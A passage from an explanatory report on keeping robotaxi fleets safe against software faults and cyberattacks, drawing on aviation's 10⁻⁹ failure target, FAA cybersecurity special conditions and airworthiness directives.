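The once-in-a-million-hours flaw from the earlier example of fast correction usually reaches the whole fleet undetected. The operator would have to wait about four months to have a 95% chance of catching it among 1,000 cars. Most releases don't justify that wait, because the flaw harms cars one at a time and the other 9,000 would miss every improvement in the meantime.

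A staged rollout cannot catch malicious code that stays dormant until the whole fleet has been updated. If the operator sees no problems for seven days and then updates every car, the code could make 10,000 cars fail in the same minute three days later. A longer trial does not solve this, because the attacker can choose a later date. Engineers can set the clocks of a few test cars forward, which would expose a simple timer but not code that waits for a command or a citywide blackout. Both methods would also miss an accidental flaw in the fallback software that only an unusual outage can trigger.

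Some operators might keep a tenth of their cars one release behind as a reserve. With weekly releases, this protects the reserve only against malicious code that acts within a week of the full release, and it leaves known weaknesses in those cars for a week longer. Operators can better protect against code that waits longer by having a second engineer review each change before release and having two separate computers build the software and compare results, so that an intruder has to compromise both computers.

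### Different software in different cars

If dormant code gets past these checks, the remaining protection is variation between cars. *CyRes* (Maple, Davies and colleagues, 2020) proposes "engineered significant differences", which means deliberately varying the software in ways that passengers and operators don't notice. The model is the human population, which survives deadly viruses because people differ.

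Suppose an operator runs four variants on 2,500 cars each. An attack that works on one of them stops a quarter of the fleet. But variants often share weaknesses, even when independent teams write them. If half of all weaknesses are common to the four variants, the average attack reaches

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 2,500 = 6,250 cars.

Four times the variety reduces the average reach of a compromise by little more than a third, and in the worst case the compromise still spreads to the whole fleet. Every variant also has to pass its own tests.

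Some ways to vary the cars in a fleet cost much less than others. Giving each car its own secret keys is fairly cheap because it doesn't change the driving behaviour that engineers tested. Arranging each car's memory in a different order is also fairly cheap, and it can defeat an attack that depends on finding something at a fixed address. Writing the route planner twice is expensive and might produce two planners that misread the same row of cones. An operator with a limited budget should probably give every car its own keys and memory layout, and write a second version only of the fallback.

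Mixing all four variants in every city is also better for traffic than giving each city its own. An attack on one variant can stop every robotaxi in a city that uses only that variant, but only a quarter of the cars in each city if the variants are mixed. Traffic jams grow much faster than the number of stopped cars, so spreading the stopped cars across cities causes less congestion.

### New software and old evidence

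After every update, evidence gathered before release may no longer be valid. Separating programs inside the car helps here too. If a formally verified kernel keeps the map program out of the brake program's memory, a new map program can't damage the brake program, and engineers can keep most of their evidence about it. They still have to repeat the tests of how the whole car behaves. Evidence about a neural network is harder to keep after retraining, because a little new training data can change how the network responds to unrelated scenes.

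Someone has to track which evidence is still valid, as aviation does when the design of an approved aircraft changes. Shankar and colleagues built Baseline DesCert, a tool that runs their checks as part of the software build, stores the results and lets engineers compare the evidence for one version with the next. It handles computer-generated evidence, such as automatic tests and code analysis. It doesn't handle road trials, such as one with a hundred cars on elevated roads, which are the slow and expensive part of gathering evidence for a robotaxi.

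The operator therefore often has to choose between patching a weakness quickly and testing the patch properly. A rough calculation helps, provided everyone treats the numbers as judgements. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that somebody uses the weakness against the fleet, and that a patch has a 2% chance of containing a serious new fault after one day of testing and a 0.5% chance after two weeks.

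| | Patch after one day | Patch after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness known only to the operator (0.1% a day) | 0.1% + 2% = 2.1% | 1.4% + 0.5% = 1.9% |
| Attack method published (1% a day) | 1% + 2% = 3% | 13.1% + 0.5% = 13.6% |

While the weakness is secret, patching quickly and waiting for full tests are about equally risky. Once somebody publishes the method, waiting is more than four times as risky. Releasing the patch in stages favours the quick patch further, since a new fault that appears soon would affect 100 cars instead of 10,000, while an attacker could still use the old weakness on all of them. The operator may also be able to switch off the weak function or keep cars off fast roads until the tests are done, which costs money but needs no new code.

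### The stop command

When an operator discovers malicious code in cars that are already driving, a patch may be too slow, and the quickest way to contain the code is to order the whole fleet to stop. Regulators want this power too, and China's draft road traffic safety law, published for comment in August 2026, would let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend a risky automated driving system. But the stop command is also a single point of failure, because an intruder who gains control of it could halt every car without compromising anything else.

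One protection is to require several people to approve the command, each with their own key. Suppose each keyholder is unreachable 5% of the time, each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and these events are all independent.

| Keys required | Chance that a needed stop can't go out | Chance per year that thieves can send a false one |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 1% |
| Both of two keys | 9.8% | 0.01% |
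| Any two of three keys | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Requiring both of two keys makes theft much harder but leaves the fleet without a stop command almost a tenth of the time. Requiring any two of three keys protects better against theft than a single key and also keeps the stop command available more of the time. This result depends on the keys being independent. If all three people sign in through one system, and an intruder breaks into that system once in 200 years on average, the yearly chance of a false stop goes back up to about 0.5%.

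The operator also has to decide what cars should do when they lose contact with the back end. If they drive only while they keep receiving permission, nobody can prevent a stop by jamming the signal, but any outage stops every car. If they drive until ordered to stop, an outage does no such harm, but an intruder can keep them moving by blocking the order. A sensible middle course is for a car that has heard nothing for some time to finish its trip, park at a kerb and take no new passengers. An explicit stop order should have much the same effect, only sooner. If a false order then parks 4,000 cars at the kerb, the operator loses a day's income, but the cars don't block ambulances as they would if they halted in their lanes.

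Maple and colleagues consider it infeasible to clean a large fleet in operation by restarting every vehicle. They argue that even if it were possible, restarting before fully understanding the attack would itself let malware in.

### Measuring how a fleet survives

Maple and colleagues base their proposal, CyRes, on fleet-wide survival. They developed it over two years through workshops and focus groups, and they assume that some attacks will succeed. An operator should improve its chances of detecting, understanding and acting on an attack, increase the number of engineered differences, and send "proactive updates" continuously so that an attacker's method goes out of date. Engineers would use conventional development only for parts whose behaviour they can fully predict. For everything else, they would add monitoring, simulate possible responses to an attack before sending one to the cars,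 withdraw a response that goes badly, and keep a log that nobody can alter. The proposal aims to produce evidence that a court or regulator could test.

Maple and colleagues measure performance as P(t), the average over all cars at time t, where 1 means everything works and 0 means nothing does. An attack begins when any car falls below 1 and ends at time T, when the fleet has recovered to an acceptable level. If nobody responds, the fleet reaches a catastrophe at time t_c. The operator is fully resilient if T is less than t_c for every possible attack. The researchers think this is unrealistic for autonomous vehicles and would settle for a level of risk that insurance can cover.

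They define resilience as the integral of P(t) over the attack, which has an odd result. Six hours at half performance gives 3, and twelve hours at half performance gives 6, so the longer attack gets the better score. Adding up what the fleet loses avoids this:

L = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − P(t)) dt.

If an attack stops all 10,000 cars for six hours, L is 6 fleet-hours, or 60,000 car-hours. Halving the response time reduces L to 3 fleet-hours. If four truly different variants confine the attack to a quarter of the fleet, L is 1.5 fleet-hours even if the response still takes six hours. Because P is an average, it doesn't reflect where the cars are, so 100 cars parked in a depot lower it as much as 100 cars stopped on a ring road.

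Quick detection helps most against an attack that spreads from car to car, because the spread takes time. An intruder in the back end can reach every car within seconds, so t_c may be over before anyone notices. The operator then needs a barrier that slows the attack. If no more than 100 cars accepted stop orders in any ten minutes, an intruder would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to stop 4,000, which is long enough for someone to intervene. The same limit would slow the operator's own emergency stop, so it has to apply to ordinary logins and not to the two-key command.

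CyRes is an extended abstract, and Maple and colleagues did not try it on a fleet. They propose that certifiers look at six quantities, including the probability of detecting a threat, the number of engineered differences and the frequency of updates, but set no minimum for any of them. Their call for frequent updates also conflicts with their requirement that each one be properly validated before release. Validation time limits how frequent updates can be, and they don't estimate it.

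## Aviation's numerical safety target and its use for cars

CyRes has no pass marks, but aviation has had a numerical standard for more than fifty years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts an airliner's design if analysis predicts that each failure that could make it crash will occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Some engineers want regulators to hold driverless cars to a similar standard. Whether the figure suits cars depends on where it came from and how manufacturers show that they meet it.

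### As reliable as a wing

In the 1970s NASA funded research into fly-by-wire control, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. NASA wanted airliners that burn less fuel, and one way to save fuel is to build an unstable aircraft and let a computer keep it steady. Such an aircraft is lost if the computer fails. The FAA first proposed that the control system should be as reliable as the wings, meaning that it should never fail, but engineers could not design to that requirement.

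By 1974, American regulations already required any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". In May of that year, the FAA told NASA in a one-page memo that it had accepted analyses predicting a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each such failure. The FAA added that the loss of all channels of a fly-by-wire system on one flight should be extremely improbable too. Lala, Landwehr and Meyer quote the memo in their 2020 column in Communications of the ACM. The figure was therefore calculated from the start, and nobody expected to observe it.

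The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to each kind of failure separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the usual reasoning starts from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. It then assumes a round number of about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, so each may have a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

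NASA then paid for two rival computers designed to be this reliable. Draper Lab designed the Fault Tolerant Multi-Processor (FTMP), and SRI International designed Software-Implemented Fault Tolerance (SIFT). Collins Avionics and Bendix built flight-worthy versions. FTMP ran its processors and memories in groups of three, and its hardware took a majority vote on their outputs. When one unit's output differed from the others, the computer cut that unit off and rearranged the rest. SIFT took the vote in software.

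The engineers used a Markov model to predict how often such a computer would fail. The model lists the states the computer can be in, such as "all working" or "one processor failed", and the rate at which it moves from one to another. Take three processors that each fail once in 10,000 hours on average. If the computer can't replace a failed one, the chance that two fail during a ten-hour flight is about

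3 × (10⁻³)² = 3 × 10⁻⁶,

or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times too high. If the computer brings in a spare within one second, a second processor has to fail during that second, and the rate drops to

3 × 10⁻⁴ × 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 1/3,600 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹.

The result now depends on whether the replacement really takes a second. Engineers measured this by deliberately putting faults into the hardware and timing the response, then used the measurements in the model. Lala (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reports a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for FTMP, which he helped to design. The calculation above covers only hardware failures, since a vote cannot catch a bug that all three processors share.

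### How a manufacturer meets the target today

The manufacturer first goes through the aircraft's functions and asks what would happen if each one were lost or malfunctioned. It then assigns each failure condition to a class. The definitions in the table come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the last two columns give the usual figures and levels.

| Class | Effect | How rare it must be | Probability per flight hour | Software level |
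|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No strict limit | None | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew overloaded, or a few people killed or badly hurt | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Engineers then divide each requirement among the systems and parts that could cause the failure, much as they do with a safety goal under ISO 26262. They follow two industry guides, ARP4754 for development and ARP4761 for the safety analysis. For parts that break at random, engineers calculate failure probabilities. For software and complex electronics, they follow DO-178C and DO-254, which set how rigorous the development must be. According to Shankar and colleagues, DO-178C has about 71 objectives, and the number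 a developer must meet depends on the class of the worst failure the software could cause. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The process for software and complex electronics doesn't produce a failure rate. The FAA calls it "development assurance", meaning planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors.

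The safety target works only if each function is put in the right class. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the company had declared that the flight control function central to both accidents was not safety-critical.

The FAA tightened the process with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September of that year. It requires that each catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause it. Engineers have to assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is. For a companion rule on the aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian authority asked the FAA to exempt single failures that a manufacturer shows to be extremely improbable. The FAA refused because it has long held that nobody can show this for a single failure.

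The rule also deals with hidden failures. Suppose a backup valve can stick without anyone noticing, and the aircraft needs it only if the main valve fails. If the backup is stuck half the time and the main valve fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the product is 10⁻⁹. The design meets the target, yet half of all flights are one failure away from disaster. Where two failures would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer now has to show that

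- adding more fault tolerance is impractical,
- the combined probability of the hidden failures is at most 1 in 1,000, and
- with one hidden failure already present, the catastrophe is still remote.

A valve that sticks once in a million hours meets the second condition if mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The manufacturer must include such checks in the maintenance instructions.

A robotaxi's fallback for a lost link is a similar part, because nobody knows it is broken until the link fails. An operator could look for such faults by disconnecting each car's link in the depot every night.

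### Ten billion hours

Nobody can confirm a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ by testing, because it would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a firm estimate.

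The two NASA researchers then examine ways around this problem. One is for developers to find and repair bugs, then extrapolate from the improvement. Using data from an experiment with real programs, the researchers calculate that one program would need 23 bugs removed, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Another option is for several teams to write the same program separately and let the versions vote, as FTMP's processors did. It is reasonable to assume that hardware units in separate boxes with separate power supplies fail independently. But in the best-known software experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million test inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing cannot rule this out for very reliable software. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts that two will fail together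 about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true figure is once in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting 100 years will probably show no joint failure, and the engineers will wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

A more encouraging result for robotaxis is that software needs less test time the less often it has to act, provided each trial is quick. For trials lasting a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the test time at over a million years for a program that handles ten inputs a second, about 32 years for one input an hour, and 16 days for one input a month. They set aside programs that act so rarely because flight controls are not among them. But the logic that decides what a car does when it loses contact with the back end acts perhaps once a month, and a simulator could run it millions of times, though the simulated outages would have to resemble real ones.

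Butler and Finelli see two choices for flight software, accepting a less demanding requirement or giving up on measuring whether the software meets it. Aviation has in effect chosen the second. It calculates the hardware's failure rate from measured parts, controls the software development process, and forbids single points of failure in case either method goes wrong. Under FAA guidance, numbers complement engineering judgement and do not replace it.

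Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, so a company that only follows them may miss a chance to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels that can be justified scientifically are fairly modest. The two positions are compatible, and these modest levels matter for cars because the figures under discussion are much less extreme than 10⁻⁹.

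### The argument that cars should follow

Lala, Landwehr and Meyer start from American road deaths. Lala's talk uses the 2016 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average of 40 miles per hour, those miles take 2.5 million hours, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle-hour. The 2018 data in the column give the same figure. Carmakers often promise that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as human drivers. If every vehicle in the country were automated and only as safe as human drivers, they would be involved in about 36,500 deaths a year.

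The table extends their figures. Its last two columns show how many hours without a death would support each claim with 95% confidence, and how long 4,000 robotaxis would take to drive those hours if each drove 4,000 hours a year.

| Compared with human drivers | Deaths per vehicle-hour | US deaths a year | Hours needed | Time for 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As safe | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 36,500 | 6 million | 4½ months |
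| 10 times safer | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,650 | 60 million | 4 years |
| 100 times safer | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 365 | 600 million | 38 years |
| 1,000 times safer | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 37 | 6 billion | 375 years |

A large fleet can therefore test the first claim and perhaps the second, which a carmaker with a few prototypes could not do. But the hours count fully only if the software stays the same. If the operator releases a new version every week, each version collects about 300,000 hours, a twentieth of what the weakest claim requires. Adding up the hours from different versions is reasonable only if each version is at least as safe as the last.

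Lala and his co-authors argue for a goal in the lower half of the table. The FAA set its failure-rate limit for fly-by-wire systems 100 to 1,000 times lower than the failure rate of human pilots, who are highly trained, and they ask why society should expect less from machines that replace ordinary drivers. They doubt the public would accept nearly 100 deaths a day, given the reaction when an Uber test car killed one pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They also think the goal is affordable, because a car's controls need to work only until it has pulled off the road, whereas an aircraft's must work until it lands. Early jumbo jets could land themselves in zero visibility, using computers that had to be extremely reliable for only two or three minutes.

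The arithmetic supports them on this point. Take the car with two braking channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If it stops within two minutes of the first failure, the chance of losing both is about

2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 2/60 ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is below 10⁻⁹ even with poor parts. If 1% of each channel's failures have a shared cause, the rate is back at about 10⁻⁶, however quickly the car stops.

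The strongest objection to the target is that more people would die while cars were held back to meet it. If cars twice as safe as human drivers replaced all driving, about 18,000 fewer Americans would die each year, and waiting for cars 100 times safer than human drivers would give up that benefit until then. Lala answers that it is very hard to justify innocent people dying for the sake of others. Many people share that intuition, but human drivers kill innocent people too. A regulator could also admit a small fleet at a lower standard and demand more as it grows, which would limit both the deaths the cars cause and the deaths caused by delay.

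Part of the gap between cars and aircraft also comes from comparing unlike figures. The 10⁻⁹ is for one failure condition, while 5 × 10⁻⁷ covers every road death, including those caused by drunk drivers and bad weather. The closest aviation figure to the road figure is the 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. If every accident counted in that figure killed everyone aboard, a passenger would face a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour, about a fifth of the American road figure. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles also gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, but manufacturers may justify another measure. Across all American driving, that rate would mean about 7,300 deaths a year.

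Rates per hour also depend on speed. If risk per mile stays the same, a human driver has half the risk per hour at 20 miles per hour as at 40, so a slow city robotaxi can match the hourly figure and still be more dangerous per trip than a human driver.

### What Bologna's engineers compared

Piancastelli and colleagues compared the car industry's standards with those for aircraft and trains. They found that cars have numerical targets only for random hardware failures, and that car standards recommend separating safety-critical functions from the rest, whereas aviation and rail require it. Aviation and rail also require maintenance and inspection throughout the vehicle's life, enforced by an authority, while carmakers and car owners largely decide these matters for themselves. Carmakers learn a good deal about reliability from cars already sold, whereas aviation uses service data to monitor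 designs that are already approved.

They suggest a target of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ failures per vehicle-hour for functions such as steering and braking. Multiplying it out for ten million cars that each run 1,000 hours a year shows how lenient that is. At 10⁻⁷ there would be

10,000,000 × 1,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 1,000

critical failures a year. The paper's text mentions "dozens" of incidents for the same fleet, but its own calculation gives 1,000. Not every failure would kill someone, and the lower end of the range would cut the number to 100.

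The comparison is a useful list of differences, but it makes aviation look stricter in one respect than it is. Its table describes redundancy as mandatory in aviation, whereas the FAA deliberately wrote "fault tolerance" instead of "redundancy" in its 2024 rule so that nobody would read it as prescribing a design. Piancastelli and colleagues say they don't mean the standards to transfer directly from one sector to the other.

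### Where the figure stops fitting

The first difficulty is the number of operating hours. In aviation, "extremely improbable" means that a failure is not expected to happen during the whole life of every aircraft of the type. Suppose 20,000 robotaxis of one type each run 4,000 hours a year for five years, or 400 million hours in total. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have an expected count of 0.4, so it would probably never happen. A popular private car might sell ten million copies, each running 1,000 hours a year for 15 years, and the same failure would then happen about 150 times. Waymo's planned fleet could therefore adopt 10⁻⁹ with its original meaning, but a mass-market driverless car would need a rate hundreds of times lower.

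The aviation classes also assume a crew. Whether a failure counts as major or hazardous depends largely on how much it adds to the pilots' workload, and the FAA recognises crew procedures as one of eleven ways of making a design fail-safe. Pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators. Lala, Landwehr and Meyer doubt that ordinary drivers could ever perform as well as pilots do, and suggest that carmakers skip level 3. An empty robotaxi has nobody whose workload could rise, so some failures that would be major in an aircraft become either harmless or dangerous, depending on whether the car can stop safely by itself.

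Perception is a bigger problem, because DO-178C traces code back to written requirements and nobody can write a complete description of what a pedestrian looks like. A neural network learns this from examples. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) report that there is no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine-learned components, and no agreed way to show that one has reached a given assurance level. They think a neural network acting alone is unlikely to be acceptable where safety requirements are moderate or high.

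Fenn and colleagues look instead at designs that surround the network with simpler parts. In one, a monitor blocks invalid output from the network. The monitor is simple enough to develop to level A, so the network might need only level C. In another, a level A backup takes over when the network fails. For a robotaxi, a monitor could check that the planned path keeps a safe distance from everything the laser sensor detects. This works for solid obstacles. But to detect that the network has classified a closed lane as open, the monitor would have to interpret the cones itself, which would make it about as complex as the network. Fenn and colleagues see a similar difficulty with the backup, since the network would have to detect its own errors before handing over.

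Every car in the fleet would run the same network, so the whole fleet would share this error too. Aviation has the same problem, because all aircraft of a type run the same software, and it relies on development assurance to keep design errors out. Without an equivalent for neural networks, an operator has only the record of miles driven, which is poor evidence about rare shared errors.

The calculation does not cover deliberate attacks. Under the FAA guidance, engineers must consider external events such as lightning, bird strikes and cabin fires, but not sabotage. The guidance lists separate documents on security. An intruder could still take control of a flight computer that meets the 10⁻⁹ target. Lala therefore also wants a car's control system to tolerate intrusions.

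The figure is also a poor fit for dispatch servers and other shared services. The FAA defines the hourly probability as the expected number of failures over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. This average is the same whether vehicles fail one at a time or together. For a server whose loss would endanger every car, 10⁻⁹ per vehicle-hour would allow one loss in 250,000 years if each car runs 4,000 hours a year. No operator could show that a server meets this limit.

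Aviation's rule against single failures applies to cars better than its numerical target does. The FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its definition concerns one aircraft, but a regulator could apply the same idea to a fleet. The loss of a server, a sign-in system or a map would then count as a single failure. The operator would have to assume that it will happen and show that the cars would still leave the traffic lanes and keep clear of ambulances. Engineers can test the loss of a server by switching it off.

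## How aviation certifies connected aircraft and corrects whole fleets

The target of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours covers faults but not sabotage, so the FAA has separate rules for intruders. For large aircraft, it still writes these rules one design at a time, nearly twenty years after it first did so for the Boeing 787. Aviation also has a way to correct a flaw in all in-service aircraft of a given type. A robotaxi regulator could borrow from both, but aviation developed them for aircraft with pilots aboard and software that changes slowly.

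### Rules for one design

When a manufacturer proposes a new feature that the ordinary regulations do not cover, the FAA can issue special conditions, which are rules for that one design. The 787 needed them because of its computer networks. One handled flight control and navigation, another the airline's business, and a third passengers' entertainment and internet access. On earlier airliners the first two had no outside connection. The 787 could link them to satellites, airline wireless systems and the internet, and could receive new software electronically. The FAA acknowledged in *Special Conditions* (2007) that neither its regulations nor its usual safety assessment dealt with unauthorised access to such networks.

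The FAA issued separate conditions for access from outside the aircraft and for access from the passengers' network. Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, objected that both drafts demanded zero risk, which nobody can demonstrate over an aircraft's whole life because threats change so quickly. Airbus argued that the only way to comply would be to cut the connections.

For outside access, the FAA adopted part of Airbus's wording, so Boeing had to identify and assess the threats and reduce the risks. For the passengers' network, the FAA kept an absolute requirement in its *Special Conditions* (2008) that the design "shall prevent all inadvertent or malicious changes" to the other two networks. This makes sense because the aircraft needs some data from outside, such as new software, but no passenger needs to change anything in the flight controls. Engineers could divide a robotaxi in the same way,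 with an absolute barrier between the entertainment screen and the brakes, and a risk assessment for the back end, whose orders the car sometimes has to follow.

Airbus also asked, "when is an identified risk considered mitigated?" The FAA's draft described the harms in words close to the definition of a "major" failure, so a manufacturer might have concluded that the FAA would accept one attack per 100,000 flight hours. The FAA did not set a rate and relied on a security analysis and detailed guidelines that applied only to the 787. Carmakers also have difficulty deciding when a risk has been mitigated, so ISO/SAE 21434 has them grade how hard an attack would be.

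The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the crew to be able to cut off the passengers' connection. The FAA left the choice to Boeing and mentioned that the system could also disconnect passengers automatically. In a robotaxi, which has no crew, only automatic disconnection would work.

Every new airliner project since the 787 has needed such conditions, and so have many modifications. The FAA issued 68 sets from 2013 to 2022, each taking about 170 hours of staff time, according to its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). Some conditions concern older aircraft that a company wants to connect. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2025) covers a data transfer unit that Universal Avionics planned to install in a list of existing models. On 1 June 2026, the agency published conditions for Honeywell's changes to the Boeing 757-200, according to Chemical Facility Security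 News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). It published conditions for the Falcon 900EX business jet on 18 June.

The wording of the FAA's special conditions has largely settled into three duties. The company must isolate the aircraft's systems or protect them from unauthorised access, prevent harmful changes whether accidental or malicious, and give operators procedures for maintaining the protections. The FAA no longer always asks for comments before issuing these conditions. It skipped that step for Universal Avionics because several earlier versions had received no substantive comments.

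### From threat to tested defence

The FAA's term for an attack is "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" (IUEI). It covers any human act that could affect the aircraft through unauthorised access to its information or system interfaces, including malicious software and effects from other systems. It excludes physical attacks and the jamming of radio signals. A crew can still fly an airliner whose radio is jammed, but jamming could stop a robotaxi fleet whose cars halt when they lose contact. A regulator who copied this definition for road vehicles would therefore leave out an attack that matters more on the road.

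RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, jointly publish three industry standards that describe how to meet the conditions. DO-326A sets out the security process up to the approval of the design. DO-356A supplies methods for assessing the risks and showing that the protections work, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. DO-355A, *Information Security Guidance for Continued Airworthiness* (RTCA, 2020), applies once the aircraft is in operation. Regulators accept this route but don't require it. Under *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, a manufacturer may propose another route but has to convince the authority.

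The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew seven practices from DO-326A and two other standards and listed them in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026). To see how the practices fit together, suppose a mechanic uses a laptop to load new flight control software.

1. The engineers describe the system that the laptop connects to and its purpose.
2. They identify what could go wrong, for instance that somebody alters the software before it reaches the aircraft. They judge how severe the effect would be and how likely an intruder is to succeed, and from this they decide how strong the protection must be.
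3. They choose measures, such as a signature that the aircraft checks before it accepts any software.
4. They build these measures into the aircraft.
5. They test whether the measures work.
6. They document the results, and the authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
7. The manufacturer and the airline keep checking the protection in service, and reassess it whenever somebody modifies the system.

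FAA engineers take part throughout certification, reviewing the network design and the manufacturer's risk assessment, approving the test plans and examining the test results from a prototype. No federal authority does this for American robotaxis before they enter service.

If the special conditions depend on action by the airline, the airline must run a network security programme for its aircraft. The programme controls access to the networks and software, and includes procedures for detecting, investigating and recovering from incidents. The FAA checks the programme as part of its oversight of the fleet. A robotaxi operator would need a similar programme, but it would also have to cover the computers that send instructions to the cars.

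The United States regulates many of aviation's ground computers separately from aircraft. In March 2023 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered airlines and airports to protect systems whose loss could disrupt operations. It later clarified that the order did not cover anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness, which is the FAA's responsibility. Even so, three of the 11 companies and organisations that GAO consulted had trouble understanding the TSA's role. If robotaxis were regulated this way, a dispatch server would fall into both categories, because losing it disrupts the service and may also leave cars standing in traffic, and each agency could assume that the other was checking it.

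As of July 2026, GAO knew of no report of a successful cyberattack on an aircraft's electronic systems. This is encouraging, but older aircraft had few connections to attack, so it is unclear how much the special conditions contributed. Communications outside the aircraft are less secure. A second GAO report, from September 2026, found that the text messages pilots and controllers exchange can be intercepted and forged because of limits in encryption and authentication. An attacker could, for example, send a false cancellation of a clearance. Airbus pointed out in 2007 that an older message system had no security requirements. A false clearance is aviation's nearest equivalent to a false trip order, but a pilot who doubts one can ask the controller by radio.

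Neither the special conditions nor the FAA's proposed general rule requires an assessment of how many aircraft a single intrusion could reach. Both concern the safety of "the airplane", so they treat a compromised server that sends software to 300 aircraft the same as one that sends it to a single aircraft. The impact scale in ISO/SAE 21434 has the same gap. This gap matters less in aviation because pilots can take over from a computer that behaves oddly, although not from every computer on a fly-by-wire aircraft.

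### A general rule that has yet to arrive

For more than a decade, the FAA has been trying to replace special conditions with one permanent rule. An advisory committee took on the task in December 2014, and its working group made unanimous recommendations in 2016. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to consider them. The agency published a proposed rule in August 2024.

The proposed rule would require manufacturers of large aircraft, engines and propellers to protect their systems from IUEI that could harm safety. A manufacturer would have to identify and assess the risks, reduce them as far as safety requires, and give operators instructions for maintaining the protections. It would have to consider each system separately and in relation to others, because an intrusion can spread between them. The rule would cover only effects on safety. For example, theft of payment details through a cabin card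 reader would fall under other laws unless the reader also gave access to the aircraft's systems.

The proposal would change little for manufacturers, because it mostly turns existing practice into a regulation. The FAA estimated that it would save about $92,000 a year itself, but had no data on what manufacturers would save. A single rule would mainly bring consistency, since conditions written project by project can diverge.

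By 1 June 2026 the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House for review, and GAO still described it as a proposal in July. The special conditions continue to protect large aircraft in the meantime. But twelve years is a long time for a rule that the industry asked for, and a regulator of robotaxis would have much less existing practice to write into a rule.

In Europe, EASA took part in the same working group and adopted its recommendations sooner, on 1 July 2020, for small aeroplanes and helicopters as well as airliners. Later European rules known as Part-IS (Regulations 2022/1645 and 2023/203) apply to organisations. EASA's *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* proposed detailed guidance for them. An organisation must assess its information security risks, treat them and run an internal reporting scheme, according to EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.I.OR*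 (2023). Part-IS is probably the more useful model for a robotaxi fleet, because it starts from the organisation and its computers.

The standards have kept changing too. A newer edition, DO-326B, exists, but the European guidance still names DO-326A, as EASA's *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* shows. Although aviation's process is well established, companies still need help interpreting it, and in July 2026 EUROCAE issued answers to their recurring questions about how to apply the standards.

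### Correcting aircraft already in service

Aircraft are certified before they enter service. If an unsafe condition appears later, authorities issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct it in every affected aircraft. A directive names the condition, the aircraft, the required action and the deadline. The action does not always involve a new part. For example, one directive from the FAA (2026), in force since 24 February, requires operators to add stricter limits to their maintenance or inspection programmes.

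Directives can also correct security flaws. Some of Bombardier's long-range business jets had network ports without locks, so an unauthorised person could connect to the aircraft's network. Canada's aviation authority ordered owners to install locks in January 2025, and the FAA sent its own order directly to known American owners in July. The FAA published the order in February 2026, which made it binding on everyone, with a deadline of 4 September, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). The FAA estimated that the order affected 1,313 American aircraft and would cost $887 for each, or about $1.2 million in all.

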